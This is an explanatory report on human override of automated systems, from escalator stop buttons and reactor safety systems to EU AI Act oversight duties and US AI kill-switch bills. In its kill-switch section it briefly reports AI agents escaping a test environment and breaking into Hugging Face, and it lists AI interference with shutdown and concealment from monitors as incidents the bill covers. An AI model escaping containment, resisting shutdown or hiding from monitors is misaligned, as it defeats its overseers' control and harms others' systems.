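# When human override of automated systems works: understanding, reaching and answering for the controls

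## What an override has to do

Many automated systems, such as escalators, aircraft autopilots and software that assesses benefit claims, work without a person directing each step. Many also have a control, which is any way for a person to change, limit or halt what the system does. A person performs an override when they use a control to replace the system's action with their own, and a stop when they use it to halt the system's activity. The emergency stop button on an escalator allows only a stop. It is about as simple as a control can be, so it is easy to see what its success depends on.

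The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Escalator Machinery and Equipment* requires every escalator to have a red button or switch at or near each landing. A cover may guard it against accidental use if anyone can readily lift the cover. Pressing the button cuts power to the driving machine, the loss of power applies the brake, and the same button cannot restart the escalator. The Pennsylvania Code also requires the button to be conspicuous, plainly labeled and accessible to the public.

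Suppose a rider's scarf catches at the foot of an escalator. Someone has to notice, understand that the machine is pulling on the scarf and that the stop button would halt it, decide to press the button themselves, and get to it. The escalator then has to stop without hurting the other people on the steps. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a case in June 2026 in which all of this happened. Passers-by in Cambridge, Massachusetts, pressed the stop button for a person whose clothing was caught in the step combs, and rescuers freed the person uninjured. The process had failed that February in nearby Somerville, where, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), staff took more than 22 minutes to make contact with a trapped man, who later died.

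Stopping an escalator suddenly can throw people down the steps. The Californian rules limit the deceleration of a descending escalator to 0.91 metres per second squared, so steps moving at half a metre per second need at least 0.55 seconds and about 14 centimetres to stop. The Maryland Department of Labor still advises riders to hold the handrail in case of a sudden stop. For escalators that count as escape routes and that staff can stop from a distance, the City of Bellevue requires either a controlled slowdown or at least 15 seconds' warning.

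Three properties of a control recur throughout the subject. The first, legibility, is how well a person can tell what the system is doing, what the control does and whether it has worked. An escalator is highly legible because riders can see whether the steps are moving and the stop button has only one function. *Know the Steps to Safety When Using Escalators*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), still has to tell riders to learn where the buttons are. The second, reachability, is whether a person can get to the control and make it take effect before the harm occurs. An escalator's buttons are at its two ends, so a rider trapped halfway up depends on somebody else to press one.

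A system is answerable if the people it affects, whether or not they have any control over it, can trigger a review or a stop and get a response from someone able to change the outcome. This is hardly an issue on an escalator, where the public can use the stop button. But a claimant whose benefit a computer has cut off has no such button and must find an official with the power to restore the payment.

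In this report, an overseer is a person assigned to monitor a system and intervene, which excludes the passer-by who presses the button. Pilots, plant operators, safety drivers and caseworkers are overseers. So is the user of an AI agent, an AI model connected to software tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text.

### In the loop and on the loop

An overseer can approve each action before the system takes it, or can watch the system work and step in when something goes wrong. These arrangements are usually called "in the loop" and "on the loop", but people use the terms loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the system cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the system produces decisions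 by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

The difference can look small. On an established scale of automation levels, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has. The difference matters when the person stops paying attention, because a system that needs approval at a gate will then do nothing, while one that can only be stopped by a switch will carry out every action.

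One person can hold both positions. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, but reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, so the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity in advance. Baum and Laux count that as an anticipatory form of being on the loop. They also include watching in real time and periodically reviewing logs, though log review can correct only later decisions.

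Baum and Laux doubt that a gate protects people better than a switch. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. On their reading, the wording of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", seems to call for a gate, and a perfunctory one might satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which they take to mean a switch and a person prepared to use it.

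This argument is about structure and does not establish how often real switches have such a person. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer on the loop must stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part, which may make the job harder. Their deliberately minimal definition of an overseer requires preparation and a position from which to intervene. It does not commit them to a fuller theory such as meaningful human control, which holds that a system must respond to human reasons.

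### What the overseer needs

At a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy tried to define human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that they defined it as a human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks. Without the mention of AI, the definition would also cover process plants and railways. It depends heavily on what counts as sufficient, and the seminar's legal working group accepted that no legal criterion alone could set that threshold.

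The seminar took its account of effectiveness largely from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which says that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The requirements depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. Examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

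Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, in particular the risk and at least one action that would reduce it. This knowledge need not be complete.

An overseer has self-control if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy self-control, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer can act on reflex and still have self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine one who hits the stop button when a robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker, and they treat this as a real decision.

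The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. A racist in charge of an admissions system could fully meet the other three conditions and use that power to mark down applicants of colour.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible. A person given a stop button that doesn't work is therefore not responsible for failing to stop the machine, even if stopping it is part of their job. The account is conceptual. Sterz and colleagues concede that working out which features of a design or a job support which condition will take considerable empirical research, and they leave open how much of each condition is enough. They list one well-documented threat, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss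 a problem because the automation did not flag it. It becomes more likely as the system becomes more reliable, because the overseer then has good reason to attend to other things.

Legibility contributes to epistemic access, and reachability contributes to causal power. Answerability matches none of the four conditions, because they all describe the overseer rather than the people the system affects. At Dagstuhl, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counted human review of contested outputs as a form of human involvement, but she noted that the AI Act's concept of oversight is much narrower.

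An overseer may meet all four conditions in general and still have no useful way to intervene when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the same seminar, therefore treats the overseer's capability and the intervention's feasibility as separate preconditions. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness to act, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility depends on whether an intervention is available, applies in the present circumstances and would address the risk. It also varies with the effort, time and money the intervention takes, the harm it does to reputation, the urgency of the situation and the damage a mistaken intervention could do.

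A station manager has the authority to stop an escalator, and stopping it causes little disruption. An air traffic controller has wide authority too, but aircraft in flight cannot be paused, as Gaube and colleagues observe in one of their worked cases. The controller has no immediately reachable safe state, meaning a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and can be left. The Dagstuhl group on autonomous driving questioned whether a driverless car has a safe state and whether a remote overseer could always enforce it. For systems in which many AI models or agents interact, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible and suggest that guardrails built in before deployment might also be needed.

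They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. These exercises suggest that the framework helps people find gaps in a design, but they did not measure whether anyone then prevented more harm.

### Seconds and probabilities

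Time pressure does not appear among the four conditions, but it can undo them. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not learn enough to act well, and that an override available for a split second may amount to no override at all. The point can be put as an inequality. Let T be the time budget, the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which harm cannot be prevented. An intervention succeeds only if

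t(detect) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(reach) + t(effect) < T

Here t(reach) is the time the overseer takes to reach and operate the control, and t(effect) is the time the control then takes to work. The available time starts at the first detectable sign, so a late alarm leaves the overseer less of it.

An invented case shows how little time there may be to spare. A scarf catches in an escalator, and 15 seconds remain before it tightens enough to injure the rider. A bystander looks round after 4 seconds, takes 2 more to see what is wrong, 3 to decide that nobody else is going to act, and 4 to reach the button and lift the cover. The brake takes 1 more, so the escalator stops after 14 seconds and the rider is unhurt. If the bystander also spends 3 seconds looking for a member of staff, every step still succeeds, but the stop comes at 17 seconds, which is 2 seconds too late. A warning signal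 of the length that Bellevue requires before some remote stops would take up all 15 seconds by itself.

Real responses can take much longer. *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), from WMSC, the commission that oversees safety on Washington's Metrorail, reports that about 57 seconds passed between a rider's fall and the station manager shutting the escalators down. That is nearly four times the time budget in the invented case, though a fall does not have the same budget as a caught scarf, and this rider was able to walk down with help before going to hospital.

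Automatic protection limits or halts a system without waiting for a person to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and walk to the controls. The Californian rules require several such devices on escalators. They cut the power if, for example, a step chain breaks, an ascending escalator reverses or an object gets wedged between a step and the side panel near the lower end. Each device responds only to the fault it was built for.

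The time each step takes varies from one occasion to the next, so an overseer has only some probability of finishing in the time available. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps. Suppose that noticing, understanding, deciding and reaching the control in time each succeed nine times in ten, given that the earlier steps did. The override then succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the machine's own safe halt is a fifth step with the same success rate, the figure falls to 59%. Making one of the four steps perfect raises the 66% only to 73%. For the override to succeed nine times in ten, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

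The condition "given that the earlier steps did" matters to the arithmetic. If an employer tests the four steps in separate drills and finds 90% for each, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the failures all happen on the same occasions, e.g. because a tired overseer fails at every step, and 60% if no two failures coincide. Good results for the separate steps are therefore weak evidence that the whole sequence will work, and a trial of the complete sequence is better evidence.

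### Three views and five questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to prioritise. Some think a person must keep the final say, because designers cannot foresee every situation and someone has to be able to overrule the machine in those they missed. Others think the machine must protect against its own failures, because human attention and reaction time are the weakest parts of the process and training can improve them only so far. A third group thinks a control is only as good as the staffing, authority and incentives of the people near it, so an organisation can weaken a control without changing the hardware.

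These views differ on five questions, most of them open to evidence. The first is whether the person can see what the system is doing, because a person who can't is guessing when they make the final decision. The second is whether they have time to act and can reach the control. When there is only a fraction of a second, there are few good alternatives to automatic protection. The third is whether people use a control that works. Frequent failures to press a working button would count against relying on the person, though the reason might equally be an employer who punishes false alarms. The fourth is whether the stop reaches the whole activity and leaves it safe, which is doubtful for an aircraft in flight and for software that has already sent its instructions elsewhere. The fifth is whether the people affected can trigger the control when the overseer sees nothing wrong or doesn't want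 to intervene.

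## The view that a person must keep the final say

The case for human authority starts with the fact that engineers can build responses only to situations they have thought of. For example, the device that cuts an escalator's power when a step chain breaks does nothing about a caught scarf. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a self-driving car that depends on road markings, which may be missing, worn or deliberately altered. The EDPS adds that a system may keep control even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers have given it a way to hand over. A person who can step in without waiting for the system to ask can deal with some of these situations.

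A person can also recognise when the system is working from false information. If a benefits program has another man's wages on a claimant's file, it can apply every rule correctly and still wrongly cut off the claimant's benefits. Running the calculation again will not reveal the mistake, but a caseworker may find it in a minute by asking the claimant where he works.

Another argument for this view is about responsibility. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute in February 2026, Ali Shah, who leads the consultancy Accenture's work on responsible AI, argued that people who rely on a business or a service expect somebody to be accountable for what it does to them. A manufacturer or a government department can answer for a harm afterwards, but at the moment of decision only someone with the power to change the outcome can take responsibility for it. The argument therefore supports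 only overseers who have real authority. On the same podcast, the legal researcher Johann Laux described nominal overseers with Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they could not prevent, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

### A missile warning in 1983

Supporters of this view often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for the country's early-warning satellites when the computers reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the system because it was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right, and the system had apparently registered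 sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. None of his reasons came from the satellite data, so a more careful calculation from the same data would not have produced them.

The case is thin evidence. Petrov could not launch anything. His task was to report, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them. Much of the story also rests on his own recollections. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds were about even, and that colleagues with a purely military education would have reported an attack. The case shows that a person can catch a false premise, but not how often people do.

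The frequency matters because an overseer who can correct the machine can also overrule it when it is right. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, r the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the overseer mistakenly overrides. Let C₁ be the cost of an uncorrected error and C₂ the cost of a mistaken override. Leaving aside the overseer's wages, the power to override reduces expected harm only if

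p × r × C₁ > (1 − p) × f × C₂

Suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and its overseer catches 80% of the errors. If a missed error and a needless override do equal harm, the power to override helps only while the overseer wrongly overrules fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. If the machine improves to one error in 1,000, that limit falls to 0.08%. But if a missed error then does 50 times as much harm as a needless override, the limit rises to 4%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the case for giving a person the final say is strongest where a needless override does little harm and a missed error does a great deal.

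### Emergency stops and control columns

Failing to stop a factory machine can take off a worker's hand, which is usually worse than the production lost to a needless stop. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, gives the person near the machine almost unconditional authority to stop it. A single human action must trigger the stop, without confirmation. The function must always be available and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protection, such as a mechanism for releasing a trapped worker. The standard also specifies that the actuator be red, and any background behind it yellow, so that someone who has never used the machine can find it.

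Once pressed, the button latches, and the stop command stays in force until a person resets the device by hand. Resetting must not start the machine. Someone has to give a separate command for that. Without these two rules, a worker reaching in to free a colleague would be safe only if nobody else touched the controls and the control program did not resume where it left off.

ISO 13850 also classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which a manufacturer may not use as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. Even the standard that most fully embodies human authority over a machine does not rely on that authority as the main protection. The manufacturer chooses, based on the risk assessment, whether the emergency stop cuts the power at once or only after bringing the machine to a controlled halt.

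Boeing designed the 777, its first airliner with fully electronic flight controls, on the published principle that the pilot has final authority over the aeroplane's operation. The flight computers resist dangerous manoeuvres but do not prevent them. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back. The pilot can keep pushing against it to bank more steeply, but if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to within about 30 degrees. Similarly, the control column becomes harder to move as the aircraft slows towards a stall. The pilot can also disconnect the main flight computers with a cockpit switch. Airbus, by contrast, sets limits that the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation.

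The argument for Boeing's approach is that a pilot may need to break a limit to survive. In February 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747, which had no such computers, lost control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. They recovered with a pull-out that put roughly five times the force of gravity on the aircraft, about twice the load its designers had allowed for. The pull-out damaged the tail, but the crew landed the plane. Supporters of pilot authority can point out that a hard limit on load might have prevented the recovery. Opponents can answer that limits on bank and pitch might have prevented the dive. US investigators partly blamed the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot.

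Boeing itself departed from the tradition with the 737 MAX. One faulty sensor could make its MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but this did not stop MCAS. The pilots had to use a separate pair of cut-out switches. Laux recalled on the podcast that the first reaction to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, was to blame the pilots.

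### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns this view into a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims. Article 14(1) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design both the software and its interface so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer, like the emergency stop in ISO 13850, is there to deal with risks that the other safeguards miss.

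Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
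- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three points concern what the overseer knows, and the last two concern what the overseer can do. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require a literal button on every system.

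In paragraph 5, the Act requires what Baum and Laux call a gate for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks a person out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the two-person rule disproportionate.

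Most of the duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act fall on the provider, who has no control over who oversees the system in use. Article 26 fills part of that gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. People affected by a decision have none of the overseer's powers, only a right to an explanation of certain decisions under Article 86.

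In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects that the stop-button clause doesn't specify who has the authority to halt a system and when, how to recognise a safe state, or who is responsible if help comes too late. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified when operation may resume, whereas ISO 13850 has strict rules on this.

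The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Laux attributed the plan for a delay to a lack of technical standards. The Act will require companies to have a person mitigate the risks, but there is no agreed method yet for doing so.

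### Kill-switch proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no equivalent of Article 14. Perez describes two cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI systems had to be stopped by other means. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before Hugging Face's own defences stopped them.

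Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In the announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Moran said the reason was "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

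The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use any of these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and the pursuit of a goal that neither developer nor operator intended. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order on its own servers; the department would have no switch of its own.

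The bill mainly requires causal power. It does not oblige a company to have anyone watching the system, or to press the switch without an order. The government can act only after an incident has happened, although Lieu's office describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". In a fast-moving emergency, a consultation between three federal officials could take all the available time, and the outcome would depend on whether the company had already acted.

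The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it, because its definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. One could argue that the agents left the test when they left its controlled environment, but the bill would still apply only if the company offered the technology to others.

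Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would put the companies themselves in charge of the switch. On 16 September 2026 he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

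Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order that set up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The order directs the panel to consider a kill switch but does not require any company to install one, according to The Indian Express (2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required shutdown capability.

At the start of December 2026, none of these measures was binding on developers. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. Paul's objection had blocked Kennedy's fast-track attempt, and California had only its panel.

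Supporters of a human final say disagree about which human should have it. The company running a system knows it best and can stop it fastest, but loses revenue by doing so. An official would not have that financial stake but would know less about the system and act later. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Kennedy says he does not trust any government with the switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also predicts that companies would satisfy the federal requirement and then stop competing on safety. He supports that prediction only by analogy with other regulation.

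### Twelve flawed assumptions

All these laws and bills assume that a person with a control will use it well. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or too optimistic. Two are about the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person in unusual cases.

Seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. They assume that the overseer has the authority to decide and a working means of overriding the system. They also expect that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone, that explanations of the output will improve oversight, and that the overseer will make up for a defective system. The remaining three assumptions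 are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

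The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate points, so they don't show how common the failures are, and some fit the points only loosely. Its example of overseers without authority is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020, when about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An advisory group could not change the algorithm, but it was also never in a position to review individual grades, as an overseer would have done.

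Defenders of the final say can accept the whole list, since they see it as describing bad design and staffing, which an employer can correct. The Polish managers could have permitted overrides, hired more advisers and told them when to step in. The EDPS takes a similar view, and its recommendations include stable contracts, fair wages, enough time for each review and freedom from reprisals for those who override. It regards oversight as one safeguard among several and does not propose abandoning it.

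This reply is convincing where the fault is a rule or budget that somebody can change, but weaker where a sensible-looking correction has already failed. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some of them with a computer's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was easy to follow, they chose less accurately. It also cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Those who received recommendations were no more inclined to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and employees tended to put the company's interests first, which a better override button would not have changed.

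One difficulty with human oversight may be impossible to correct. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes, observed that an employer installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight those policies expect.

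An employer can test whether the faults can be corrected. Laux gives the example of an overseer who receives two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad. On a checklist, that person would count as instructed. Laux would test afterwards whether the overseer can use the instructions, and he would want researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way before anyone relied on it. He concedes that such testing is slow and expensive, unlike a checklist.

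## The view that the machine must protect against its own failures

Better instructions and testing do not help an overseer who has two seconds to act. People who hold the second view therefore conclude that the machine should detect its own failures and limit or halt what it does. They would keep human judgement for decisions that allow time for it. Much of their case goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants that ran by themselves until something went wrong.

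### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. Bainbridge points out that designers make mistakes too, and that operators keep whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and she argues that automation makes people worse at both.

Physical skills decay without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots the target and then undershoots it. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a novice again. That makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Since operators take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual,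 but lack of practice has left them with less.

Knowledge fades in the same way. Many of the people overseeing automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that the next generation would have the skills automation still relied on. Even an expert needs time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once must act on very little information.

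Monitoring an automated system is no easier for operators. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments and states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her wording is stronger than Mackworth's results, in which observers missed more signals after the first half-hour but still caught most of them.

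Finally, a computer decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable overall, and Bainbridge calls even this impossible if a company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Given time, though, the caseworker can still catch a false premise by asking a claimant where he works, because the answer comes from outside the computer.

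Bainbridge's remedy depends on how fast a process fails and how easily it can stop. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If the plant can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can do it. For somewhat faster failures, operators need to practise on a realistic simulator until their responses are automatic, and the machine should take any actions they have no time for. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, even an operator who had been controlling the plant by hand would be too late. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. She concludes that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

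Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until compensation is no longer possible. She therefore wanted the automation to monitor the process for unusual changes and to make its own failures obvious. She thought that the most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

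In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge that borrows her title, Strauch recalls that people called for removing human operators from such systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He counts Bainbridge among those who explained why this would make matters worse. Supporters of automatic protection can therefore cite her on failures that develop in seconds, but not for removing operators in general.

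### Process plants and reactors

Process plants follow her advice on fast failures by using safety instrumented systems. Each consists of one or more sensors, a logic unit and a device that acts on the process, such as a valve. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the logic unit closes the valve on the feed line without waiting for the operator. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, calls for keeping them separate from the ordinary controls, because a failure of those controls may have caused the pressure to rise.

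The standard grades each protective function by how often it may fail when needed. A level 1 function may fail once in every 10 to 100 demands, a level 2 function once in every 100 to 1,000, and a level 3 function once in every 1,000 to 10,000.

An operator's response to an alarm counts for much less. If the alarm comes from the ordinary control system, engineers may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which means assuming that the response fails at least one time in ten. To claim even that, they normally have to show that the original fault would not also disable the alarm, and that the operator has a defined response and time to carry it out. The claim becomes doubtful in an alarm flood, when so many alarms sound that the operator cannot tell which one matters.

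Suppose that the pressure control on a vessel fails once in 10 years, and that the vessel then bursts unless an operator or an automatic shutdown system steps in. An operator who fails one time in 10 would reduce the rate to one burst in 100 years. A shutdown system that fails one time in 100 would reduce it to one in 1,000 years, and both together would reduce it to one in 10,000. But if the alarm relies on the same sensor whose failure caused the problem, the operator never hears it, and the rate returns to one burst in 1,000 years. These numbers are invented, but engineers routinely do this kind of calculation, and most of the protection usually comes from the machine.

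Nuclear regulators go further and expect designers to do without the operator for an initial period. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets this period at about 30 minutes from the first indication that the plant needs protection. During that time, the safety systems should keep the plant within its limits without relying on an operator to start, moderate or disable them. The guide interprets two of ONR's general principles, one on automatic initiation and one on time for human intervention. The new edition of those principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is a consultation draft, so the wording may change.

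Germany's standard for reactor protection also uses 30 minutes. The safety case for the EPR, a French-designed reactor, assumes 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, instead adds separate allowances for diagnosing the event and carrying out the response. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours without any operator action.

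All of these are design assumptions, not measurements of how long people take. An operator may act sooner, and ONR's guide also considers actions within the 30 minutes, but the designer may not depend on them. In the time-budget inequality, the designer has to assume that noticing, understanding, deciding and reaching the control take half an hour, and then build a plant that stays safe for that long without operator action. The guide has good reason to mention disabling a safety system as well as starting one. At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling started automatically, and the operators turned it down because a misleading water level reading convinced them that the reactor had too much water.

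### Aircraft that limit the pilot

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automatic protection has to keep it flying safely. Airbus has built such protection into its airliners since the A320 in 1988. The sidestick sends the pilot's inputs to the flight computers, which in normal operation will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or raise the nose beyond 30 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick.

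The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When the measured angle passes a threshold, the computers lower the nose, so a pilot who needs as much lift as possible can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the stall is.

In January 2009 the captain of a US Airways A320 pulled his sidestick fully back moments before landing on the Hudson River, after both engines had lost thrust when they struck geese. American investigators noted that the aircraft's stall protection let him do this without risking a stall. They also found that in the last seconds the software had kept the nose lower than he commanded. All 155 people on board survived.

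The argument for automatic protection is strongest when the pilot is unconscious. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while his instructor was still radioing him to recover.

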